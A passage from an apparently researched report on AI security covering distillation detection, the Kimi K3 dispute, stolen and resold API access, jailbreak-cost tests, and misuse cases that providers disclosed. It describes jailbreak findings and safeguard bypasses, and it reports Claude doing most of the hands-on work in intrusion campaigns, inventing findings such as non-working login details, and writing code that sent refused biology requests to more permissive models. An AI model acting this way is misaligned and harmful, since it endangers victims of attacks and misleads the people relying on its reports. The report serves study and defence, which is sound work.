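Fine-tuning reduces the loss, which is averaged over the tokens and is lower when the model predicts the text better. Suppose the loss fell from 0.50 to 0.45 on candidate A's text, which is simple, and from 0.90 to 0.60 on candidate B's. B is the more likely teacher, because the loss fell by 0.30 on its text and by only 0.05 on A's. A test without a reference would point to A, because the later version still predicts A's text better.

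This method identified the right teacher for all 19 students. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates as the teacher of seven published models known to have learned from it. However, when Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces, the method failed on all seven. This matters for closed models because most of their providers hide those traces.

Choosing the most likely teacher from a list is also easier than deciding whether distillation took place at all. To decide that, the researchers had to set a threshold for how far the top candidate must lead the next. A threshold tuned on their own students gave the right verdict in 85.5% of those cases but in only 53.6% of cases involving the published models, barely better than chance. Tuning it on other students of R1 raised accuracy on the published models to 92.9%. But when the threshold came from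 experiments with different teachers, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases in which the true teacher was missing from the list. Investigators of a new model usually don't know how strong a mark its real teacher would leave.

Rawat and colleagues also tried the method on three developers' models whose parent models are unknown. They call the results preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the group.

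- **QwQ-32B**, from Alibaba, appeared closest to DeepSeek-R1. The dates fit, since DeepSeek released R1 between the preview version of QwQ and the final one. R1's weights were already public, so this would not be a leak from a closed model.
- **DeepSeek-R1** itself ranked o1 and Alibaba's QwQ preview near the top. It also scored high on a test for o1's habit of using unusual characters. But its score of 0.937 was about 13 times the highest score among students that had definitely trained on o1. Something besides o1's influence probably raised it, perhaps the much older and smaller DeepSeek model that served as the reference.
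- **GPT-OSS**, OpenAI's open-weight family, appeared closest to DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview. Taken literally, this would mean that OpenAI had copied DeepSeek. A likelier explanation is that all three show o1's influence. The researchers also had no suitable earlier version to use as a reference and fell back on GPT-2 XL, from 2019.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

On July 22, 2026, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. AFP's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026) summarised the charge as covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model, which overstates what distillation does. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented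 no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, and that researchers disagreed about whether the release dates made this possible.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that K3 launched on July 15, only two weeks after Fable's public release on July 1. He wrote sarcastically that Moonshot had trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). His post was not a formal company statement. Other critics of the accusation called it "political" and "reckless", and argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. If they are right about copyright, distillation may not be theft, but Moonshot could still have done it.

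Xian's argument makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 from the start on Fable's answers. It doesn't rule out a late round of fine-tuning, since a well-organised campaign can collect millions of answers in two weeks and fine-tuning can be quick. It also doesn't apply to older Claude models, which Moonshot could have queried for months.

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues published the most detailed public comparison in August 2026, in an appendix to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. They used hidden reasoning traces they had recovered from Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to test Kimi K3, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and several other open-weight models. They didn't compare any of the open-weight models with Fable 5, so their results can't confirm or refute the specific White House claim.

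In the main experiment, the researchers gave Kimi K3 the first 1% of Opus's reasoning, often fewer than ten tokens, on each of 30 hard exam questions. K3 then wrote the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer. The researchers measured how many of the short phrases (one to three tokens) at the start of Opus's answer also appeared in K3's. As a baseline, they let K3 answer without the borrowed opening. They repeated the procedure with Inkling, another open-weight model.

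A second set of experiments compared each model's reasoning with Opus's on 90 mathematics and programming problems, with and without an opening borrowed from the first four words of Opus's trace. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell each model's reasoning from Opus's by its character patterns. A score of 1 means the classifier separated the two perfectly, and 0.5 means it did no better than chance. They also listed each model's 40 most characteristic phrases and counted how many it shared with Opus. The table gives each measure without the borrowed opening, then with it.

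| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer overlap with Opus, science and mathematics | 0.160 → 0.305 | Not measured | 0.205 → 0.217 |
| Answer overlap with Opus, other subjects | 0.203 → 0.289 | Not measured | 0.239 → 0.241 |
| Classifier score against Opus | 0.99 → 0.97 | 0.99 → 0.94 | 0.98 or higher in both |
| Characteristic phrases shared with Opus, out of 40 | 0 → 12 | 0 → 15 | 4 at most |
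| Median length of reasoning, in tokens | 5,700 → 2,500 | 17,600 → 7,800 | About the same |

When given Opus's opening words, K3 moved towards Opus's answers on 29 of the 30 questions, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Inkling's answers barely moved. When K3 and Inkling were given each other's openings, neither model's answers moved significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. So K3 doesn't simply imitate whichever model supplies its first words.

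However, without the borrowed opening, K3's answers had less in common with Opus's than Inkling's answers did. Even with the opening, the classifier could almost always distinguish K3's reasoning from Opus's. The shared phrases were mostly a few mannerisms, such as variations on "hmm let me reconsider". Part of the shortening was a general reaction to unfamiliar text, because an opening from the older Kimi K2.5 also shortened K3's reasoning, to 3,500 tokens.

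Panfilov and colleagues also calculated how many attempts each model would need, on the median question, to reproduce the next 16 tokens of Opus's text exactly. K3 would need about 10 billion attempts for the reasoning, which rules out practical memorisation. For the visible answer, after the 1% opening, K3 would need about 400,000, while Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Flash would each need more than 100 trillion.

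When given no text from another model, K3 most resembled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with which it shared 12 characteristic phrases. On ten contest mathematics problems, K3 could reproduce 16 tokens of Sol's answer in as few as 100 attempts after its own reasoning, while no other model tested could do so within 100 million. If resemblance is evidence of distillation, the evidence for distillation from OpenAI's model is at least as strong as the evidence for distillation from Anthropic's.

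The researchers write that their analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". Their set of problems was small, the recovered traces may contain errors, and different hosts may have run the open models differently. But they ran K3 through independent hosts for the answer tests, so Claude answers forwarded by Moonshot can't explain those results.

### Other reasons for a resemblance

Models can pick up one another's habits from the public web, which now contains a great deal of AI-written text. This makes a model's answer about its own name weak evidence of copying, and it weakens any claim based on the style of visible answers. It explains less well why K3 differed from the other models in the experiment, since all their developers presumably train on web text, or why Kimi K2.6, an earlier model from the same company, showed almost none of K3's shift towards Opus's mannerisms. Moonshot's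 training apparently changed between the two versions. But K3's training data could have included newer web pages, and some providers used to return reasoning traces openly, so older traces may still be in circulation.

Shared training data and common suppliers are harder to rule out. If Moonshot and Z.AI had bought the same collection of Claude conversations from a vendor, K3 and GLM-5.2 might both react to Opus's words while models from other companies did not. DR Tulu shows that a model can learn from Claude through somebody else's tool. One open model can also learn habits from another. GLM-5.2's reasoning was unusually similar to Kimi K2.5's even without a borrowed opening, so GLM-5.2 may have learned from Kimi as well as, or instead of, Claude.

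This objection applies to Rawat and colleagues' findings about the ancestry of R1 and GPT-OSS, since a shared ancestor could produce the same pattern. It doesn't affect their results for student models whose teachers were already known, or the developers' own accounts, which don't require anyone to infer training data from a model's style.

The tests on Kimi K3 support a narrower finding, that it probably learned from text that originated with Claude or with a model trained on Claude's outputs. They can't show who collected that text. Anthropic's account records show that Moonshot used Claude's API from May to July and that such campaigns mostly targeted Opus models. Together, the tests and records make it likely that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Opus's outputs. The public evidence that it used Fable 5 is much weaker.

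It makes little difference to the spread of capabilities whether a developer queried Claude directly or bought the answers from someone who had. Either way, a model that Anthropic doesn't control has gained the skill, and banning the developer's accounts would stop only the direct queries.

A student model can also show a detectable resemblance to its teacher without having learned much from it. Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher of a small Qwen model trained on only 32 examples, far too few to account for a frontier model's abilities.

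## Case reports of stolen keys, resold access and intrusions

Banning a company's accounts does little if the company can buy access from someone else. The distillation campaigns used accounts from a grey market, where most customers only want to use the models and some of the accounts sold are stolen.

### What a stolen key gives

Anyone who steals an API key can send requests to the model until the owner or the provider cancels the key, and the owner gets the bill. Credentials for a company's whole cloud account can be worth more than a single key. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several incidents Google investigated, intruders switched on AI services the victim had never used.

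The thief never gets the weights, and once someone cancels the key, only the saved answers are left.

### Storm-2139

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over stolen access to its Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the network behind the theft Storm-2139. Its members collected customer credentials exposed in public sources, used them to enter accounts, and bypassed the restrictions on the models' output. They then resold the access with instructions for making forbidden content. Buyers mostly used it to make sexual images, often of celebrities without their consent. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, identifies the image generator as OpenAI's DALL-E.

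Microsoft amended its complaint in February 2025 to name four defendants, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The company said it had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. Microsoft alleged that the Hong Kong defendant had a version of the group's software built for Google's cloud, along with what appeared to be stolen Google keys. If so, no single provider could have shut the network down by securing only its own service.

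The network's size is uncertain. After the court unsealed the case in January, members began blaming one another, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers. In one message accusing other people, the sender alleged that a resale service had more than 3,500 users and was potentially stealing millions of dollars' worth of Azure use.

The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation, and Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases with entries up to June 2026, mentions the seizure but no arrest or conviction. The list reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two other cases, so it would probably have included any in this case.

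In this case, the account checks failed to distinguish thieves from customers, and the content restrictions also failed. But Microsoft could still cancel the keys, and nobody acquired a copy of DALL-E. Buyers who lost access could have turned to an open-weight image model, which Kapoor and colleagues had identified as a considerable risk for this kind of abuse. The seizure may therefore have done more to protect Microsoft's customers from theft than to prevent abusive images.

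### Losses since 2024

Security companies call this kind of theft LLMjacking, after cryptojacking, in which criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, writes that the technique isn't new but the trade around it seems to be maturing. Some criminals now specialise in breaking in, and others in running gateways that pool and resell stolen access.

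Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on November 2, has the newest figures, drawn from incidents that Mandiant, Google's security business, investigated in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. In some cases, charges exceeded $100,000 in a day, and Muncaster quotes Google as saying that the total at some organisations reached $1 million before access ended. In one incident, the intruders made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours.

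Sugue reports another case, in which a resale service ran up almost $1 million in model costs on a victim's account while offering customers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. If the service had paid the bill itself, it would have needed about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to cover it.

These cases don't show how common such thefts are. Google mentions "multiple incidents" in 2026 but doesn't give a count or the number of companies at risk. The known cases are also a biased sample, because a victim is much more likely to notice an extra $100,000 on a bill than an extra $50. The typical theft is therefore probably smaller than these, and there are probably more thefts than anyone has recorded. Someone who wanted a few dangerous answers would add very little to the bill, so the misuse that worries safety researchers most is among the least likely to be noticed this way.

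Some people get unauthorised access without stealing anything. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified 513 open-source projects that turn the free access offered through an AI company's own app or website into an API for other programs. One example it cites turned the customer-service chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a coding assistant. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved.

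Developers created 93% of these projects in 2026, which suggests rapid growth, although the count misses older projects that people have deleted. About half the projects used the DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT websites. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so people who use the DeepSeek and Qwen sites this way probably do so more to avoid the cost of running a model than to get around restrictions on access.

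### Transfer stations as a business

Transfer stations resell access to American models, mainly to people in China. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, reports that the customers include professors, students, programmers, hobbyists, companies and smaller resellers who buy wholesale (Qian, 2026). Customers commonly pay one yuan (about 14 US cents) for usage officially priced at a dollar. Access to Anthropic's models sometimes sells for a tenth of the official price.

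Several practices keep prices this low. Resellers collect discounts and unused allowances, and split flat-rate subscriptions among several customers. Some accounts cost the reseller almost nothing because someone paid for them with a stolen card, though Qian could not determine how many. Operators may also deliver a cheaper model than the customer ordered, or make money from records of customers' conversations.

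Remler and Hayum report that the leading Claude reseller on Chinese shopping sites had completed over 50,000 transactions, though one customer may account for many of them. They also describe a single network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. CloseAI, which advertises itself as Asia's largest transfer platform for businesses, claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients. That client list is marketing, but CloseAI also lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses, which means it expects to lose accounts and prices its service accordingly.

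The best evidence of how many people use such services comes from academic research. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched the published code behind papers accepted at two 2024 machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Of the 92 projects that used language-model APIs, 21 used an unofficial reseller. They then traced those resellers' addresses through other public code and identified 17 services that had supplied 187 papers. This method misses anyone who removed the reseller's address before publishing, so it probably undercounts.

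Many buyers may not have received the model they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three of the services by comparing their answers with those of known models, and 11 failed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a set of medical questions through the official API but only about 37% through each of the three services. Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed test is consistent with a swapped model but doesn't prove that the model was swapped. Qian describes this study as an audit of all 17 services, though the performance tests covered only three.

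Sales figures therefore overstate how many people reached a frontier model. Disappointed customers also have little recourse, because unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17 services and four of the services have since closed.

### Why regional bans hold poorly

Anthropic has repeatedly added checks to keep out users in China. It requires a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address. In September 2025 it excluded companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they are based, and in April 2026 it began asking some users for a government identity document and a live photograph.

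Qian argues that each new check has created a business that sells a way past it. To get past the identity check, some sellers recruit people in poorer countries to verify accounts that others will use. Different people obtain the accounts, run the transfer stations and find the customers, so the rest of the market survives when a provider shuts down one operator. Qian estimates that a replacement can appear within hours.

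Blocking the traffic is also difficult. Remler and Hayum found a concentration of transfer-station software in Hong Kong and Singapore, where the same cloud companies and networks also carry legitimate traffic. Unregistered AI services are illegal in China, but Qian reports that the authorities rarely pursue small ones and have little interest in keeping developers away from American models.

Despite the ban, a programmer in Shanghai may pay a tenth of the official price for Claude, but the service is unreliable and its operator can read every request. Many people accept these terms, which suggests that closed models still offer something open ones don't. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* gives no sales figures, but its reporter met academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies who preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing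 code. They could have downloaded a capable Chinese model for free. Anthropic has therefore kept some exclusivity in China, though it has lost much of its control over who uses Claude there.

Qian warns that a terrorist could hide behind a transfer station as easily as a student could, and argues that the station's operator, not the AI company, controls the model for such users. The warning is reasonable, but the claim about control goes too far, because the filters used by the model's host still apply to resold requests. But the host can no longer connect one person's requests across many accounts or permanently ban them. Transfer stations therefore weaken account checks and bans more than they weaken filters, although someone who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking requests can exploit both weaknesses.

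### How resold access can outlast a ban

Resold access has its most lasting effect when it feeds distillation, because a ban doesn't remove the answers a customer has already saved. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that Chinese AI companies use transfer stations to get around regional restrictions and make their requests harder to trace. Ordinary customers' coding and translation requests go through the same accounts, which helps disguise the companies' requests.

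The stations could also supply training data without running a campaign of their own. An operator can keep each customer's prompts and the model's answers, which for programming work may include long attempts at real problems and the customer's corrections. Several Chinese developers have said that operators make their profit from these records and offer cheap access only to attract customers. Qian treats systematic sale of the records as unverified. Anthropic's report that SenseTime bought records of Claude conversations from data vendors makes such a trade more plausible, though it doesn't establish that the records came from transfer stations. Model swapping lowers the records' value, since a buyer may pay for Claude's answers and get a weaker model's.

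At the illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, thieves who ran up $1 million in charges on stolen keys could generate about 67 billion tokens, ten times Epoch AI's estimate of the data used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1. The actual number would be lower because part of any bill covers the text that users send. Neither Muncaster nor Sugue reports that thieves used stolen keys for distillation, and Google describes their aim as making money.

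### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic offered the model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected users. According to Fortune (2026), one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training company, to guess where the model was hosted.

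The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group, which met in a private Discord channel, gained access on launch day. It still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Members said they had not used the model for cyberattacks. The AI Track's *Anthropic Investigates Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Preview* attributes this restraint partly to a wish to avoid detection.

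Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. A spokesperson added that the incident had not affected Anthropic's own systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*. The central claim is still credible, because the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*. The claim that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models comes from only one person, who is connected with the group.

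Nothing in these reports suggests that the group obtained the weights. It gained the same kind of access a stolen key would have given it, but to a model that almost nobody outside Anthropic was supposed to use. Restricting a model to a short list of users evidently doesn't help much if a contractor's access is poorly secured. The public learned of the intrusion because members of the group talked to a journalist, and a group that meant to attack someone would have had good reason to keep quiet.

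### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights

Bengio and colleagues found that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. The 2026 cases described here don't change that finding, because they all involved use of a hosted model. The best-known leak of weights, from Meta's first LLaMA model in March 2023, began with copies that Meta had shared with approved researchers.

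The clean record is only partly reassuring. In a 2024 RAND study, Nevo, Lahav and their co-authors listed 38 ways an attacker might obtain weights, including bribing staff and breaking into suppliers. They described five levels of security for defending against attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states, and thought that protection against those states would require much more investment over several years. In June 2026, Remler and Hayum wrote that American companies had invested heavily in cybersecurity and in programmes to detect disloyal staff, but this investment doesn't show that the defences would stop a determined state.

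Stolen weights could also go unnoticed for longer than a stolen key. The thief would run the model on other machines, so the developer would see no unusual requests and no customer would get an unexpected bill. A developer that discovered the theft might not announce it, and an intelligence agency that stole the weights would have no reason to.

The distillation campaigns provide some indirect evidence that the accused Chinese companies didn't have the weights of the models they were querying. The routes that the NSA, CISA and the FBI list in their summary are all ways of sending requests to a model that someone else hosts. If Alibaba had had Claude's weights and enough chips, it could have produced as much text as it wanted, along with the token probabilities that an API withholds, and would have had little reason to spread its requests over almost 25,000 disguised accounts.

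## Tests of the safeguards on hosted models, and reports of misuse

Someone with an account, whether opened honestly, bought from a reseller or stolen, still has to get past the model's safeguards to obtain forbidden help. A jailbreak can do this but, unlike distillation, doesn't give the user a model of their own. The user still needs the provider's server for each new answer, and the provider may close the account or fix the weakness first. The harm therefore depends on how hard a jailbreak is to find and how much the user gets done before the provider notices.

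### What it costs to find a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of government research on more than 30 frontier systems. Testers found a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests, for every system whose safeguards they tested. The answers they got with these jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

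The effort needed to bypass safeguards varied widely between systems. For one leading system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. For another, released six months later, this took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the subjects developers guard most heavily, and the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Two systems are too few to establish a trend. The Institute also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and that some harmful requests needed no jailbreak at all.

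The strength of a model's safeguards depends heavily on the subject of the request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, gave jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers often build a filter for one subject and leave the rest to general refusal training. It is also easier to block a subject that few customers have an innocent reason to ask about. More capable models were little better protected. In a comparison by the Institute, models' scores on a science test explained less than 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The Institute thinks the variation comes mostly from how much work developers put into their defences.

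In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that it had tested four hosted models with several hundred thousand prompts on chemical, biological, cyber and similar threats. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, and estimated what an attacker using its own automated tools would spend to find one. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 to cover every subject tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times the $58 for Grok.

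These prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort. On some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also tested only some known kinds of attack, so a cheaper attack on the two strongest models may exist. An intelligence service could easily afford $14,000 and could then reuse the attack until the provider noticed.

Attackers can also choose which model to target. Someone whom Fable refuses can spend $58 on Grok instead, and FAR.AI concludes that overall security depends greatly on the weakest frontier model within reach. This holds for any task the weakest model can do, but a better-defended model's safeguards still restrict access to capabilities the others lack.

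OpenAI's own figures show a large improvement within a few months. On its cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%. But an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time, compared with over 99% for the older model. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next, so the true figure for Astra is probably lower. Each failed attempt on a hosted model also gives the provider another chance to notice the attack.

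GPT-5.6 Sol failed 41% of OpenAI's tests but withstood FAR.AI's attacks. The results probably differ because OpenAI was measuring what the model refuses by itself, while FAR.AI attacked the hosted service with its filters running. The two groups also used different attacks, and FAR.AI counted only jailbreaks that worked at least three quarters of the time.

People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. A fixed test like FAR.AI's is more useful than such claims because it applies the same definition to every model.

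### Protection that stays on the server

An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, shows how much refusals can depend on classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared several versions of the model. In one early version, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers, so only the model's own training could produce a refusal. That version rarely refused a set of requests for help with evading biological screening. GPT-6 Astra had not behaved this way in a similar test. The versions with full production safeguards refused the requests from the start. After SecureBio reported the early version's low refusal rate, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set.

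If OpenAI had published the early version's weights, users would have received the safeguards that had failed but not the classifiers that compensated for them.

A host can also treat some customers differently from others. OpenAI treats accounts more strictly if it assesses them as higher risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms. Fable, for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A developer that publishes weights can't do this, because anyone who obtains them has access to all of the model's capabilities.

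A developer cannot withdraw a model after releasing its weights, but a provider can cut off access to a hosted model within days of its launch. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The suspension had nothing to do with a jailbreak, and Anthropic later restored access.

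These controls also hinder legitimate work. Fable 5 blocks penetration testing, in which security professionals break into a client's systems with permission to find weak points. Anthropic says this differs from a crime in who does the work and with what authorisation. A filter that checks only the text of a request cannot reliably determine either. Anthropic expects to keep blocking penetration testing until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

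### The same safeguards on a downloaded model

The UK AI Security Institute found that removing the refusals from a downloaded model is cheap and takes only basic techniques. According to Davies, compromising a closed model takes 15 times as much effort as compromising an open-weight one.

That factor probably understates the difference. Someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model only has to do it once and can share the altered copy, while a jailbreak for a hosted model works only until the provider finds and fixes it.

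The Institute, however, was comparing open-weight models with well-defended closed models. Breaking an open-weight model took about as long as breaking a less well-defended hosted system, or as getting a better-defended one to help with a subject its developer had not prioritised. For those systems and subjects, the hosted safeguards were barely more effective than those on an open-weight model, although the provider still had logs and could close accounts.

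Developers of open-weight models have one safeguard that still works after download, which is to leave harmful material out of the training data so that the model never learns the skill. The Institute reports early evidence that this can work without harming other abilities, but says it is unclear how precise and effective it can be in practice. The method might work for narrow knowledge about pathogens but seems less promising for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

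FAR.AI found in 2025 that customers who were allowed to fine-tune some closed models could use that service to remove much of the models' tendency to refuse requests, even though the provider kept the weights.

### Misuse that Anthropic found on its own service

Tests measure what a determined expert can get from a model, but not how often people try or what they achieve. The best public source on actual misuse is Anthropic, which has published more detail than its competitors. One of its analyses covers 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This figure can't show what share of misuse Anthropic catches, because it excludes the accounts the company missed.

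In the best-known case, from mid-September 2025, attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human operator for 5 to 20 minutes.

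The group had misled Claude about the purpose of the work, but the sustained volume of activity eventually exposed the operation. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. Anthropic hasn't said when the campaign began, so its full length is unknown. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting login details that didn't work, which hampered the group because the operators had to check everything.

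Anthropic may have closed the accounts too late for some victims. It found signs that the group had already passed its access to their networks on to other teams, and banning the group from Claude doesn't cut off that access.

The cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 include several with more targets or confirmed break-ins. The table sets six operations side by side.

| Operators | Known duration | What they achieved | How it ended |
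|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | Detected in mid-September, start date not given | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Bans over ten days; some access to victims probably handed on |
| Russian-speaking spies, 2026 | Not given | Over 20 targets; email records from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 identity records | Anthropic disrupted the activity and warned authorities |
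| Chinese-speaking group including two students, 2026 | At least a month | About 50 targets; over a dozen possible unknown software flaws in one month | Bans and extra monitoring |
| Suspected affiliates of the crime group ShinyHunters, 2026 | About three weeks on one stolen key | Data on about 200 customers of one software company; over a terabyte from another victim | Bans; Anthropic contacted victims |
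| One French-speaking activist, spring 2026 | A month | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets; 12 to 26 gigabytes of data | Anthropic disrupted the campaign |
| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Not given | Guidance software for a rocket, whose test flight apparently failed | Bans; the group kept its own simulation tools |

In perhaps the most striking campaign, the activist, working alone and entirely on stolen API keys, got into a third of the organisations on the list, including victims connected with European politics. Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer tell from an attack's sophistication whether a state or an individual is behind it. But none of the operations needed a wholly new kind of attack. The attackers mostly used Claude to do familiar work faster and on more targets at once.

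Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and it chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't represent typical misuse. Some of the cases have outside support. Microsoft separately described the method the Russian-speaking group used against hotel guests, and outside investigators alerted Anthropic to a campaign to spread Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic.

Providers can sometimes stop an operation before its victims or audience know it exists. In one influence campaign Anthropic found, a French advertising agency used Claude to write at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites. Most attracted little visible interest from real readers before Anthropic removed the account.

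Anthropic found misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in only one of the cases it described, which involved distillation. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the stronger safeguards on Fable work, because Fable 5 launched only in June, near the end of the period the cases cover, and undetected misuse wouldn't appear in the report.

### What users did after a refusal or a ban

The biological cases in the same report show the effect of safeguards more clearly. In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape immunity. The requests came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries covert access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the network that carried the traffic, but the operator was back within days.

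The operator also set the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code for this, which the developer had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. It later helped to edit the output of the chikungunya research. The filter had blocked the grant application as Anthropic intended, but the ban was of little use, and the researchers could turn to other models. The platform's users also continued to reach Claude through partners that retain no customer data, so the provider's record of what they did had large gaps.

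Another researcher in an unsupported region spent several weeks, and thousands of messages, using Claude to plan work on adapting bird flu to mammals. Filters on the stronger models limited this person to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these gave mostly clerical help, much less than a stronger model would have given. The company is judging its own safeguards, though its estimate is consistent with its earlier tests of what such models can do. If the estimate is right, the safeguards reduced the quality of the help the researcher got, even though they didn't prevent the researcher from using Claude.

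In three other cases, requests got past the filters without a jailbreak. In one, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on how viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, which is a normal way to study it, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen its ability to evade immunity. In the other two, researchers redesigned toxins, largely for medical purposes, judging by their requests. Anthropic had built its filter to keep novices from making known biological weapons, not to judge the intentions of professional scientists. It now thinks it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

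### Whom the safeguards hold back

This evidence could mean that imperfect safeguards make closed and open models alike in practice, since an expert can break the safeguards on either. That is largely right about refusals when the user is a state agency or a well-organised criminal group. Such groups can spend several hours of an expert's time or $14,000, hold spare accounts, and send whatever one model refuses to another. The Chinese-linked campaign breached high-value targets before Anthropic stopped it. It is also right for people of modest skill who want something that developers barely guard against, or that the weakest hosted model can provide for $58.

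The argument is less convincing about the provider's records. Anthropic could warn victims of the 2025 espionage because the attackers' commands went through its servers. If a group ran its own model, investigators would have to find traces on the victims' networks without a model provider's help. Even a skilled attacker therefore risks exposure by using a hosted model, and several evidently accepted that risk to get a better model. Defenders lose some of this advantage when the attacker uses stolen keys or a reseller that mixes many people's requests, and all of it if the provider notices only after the data has been taken.

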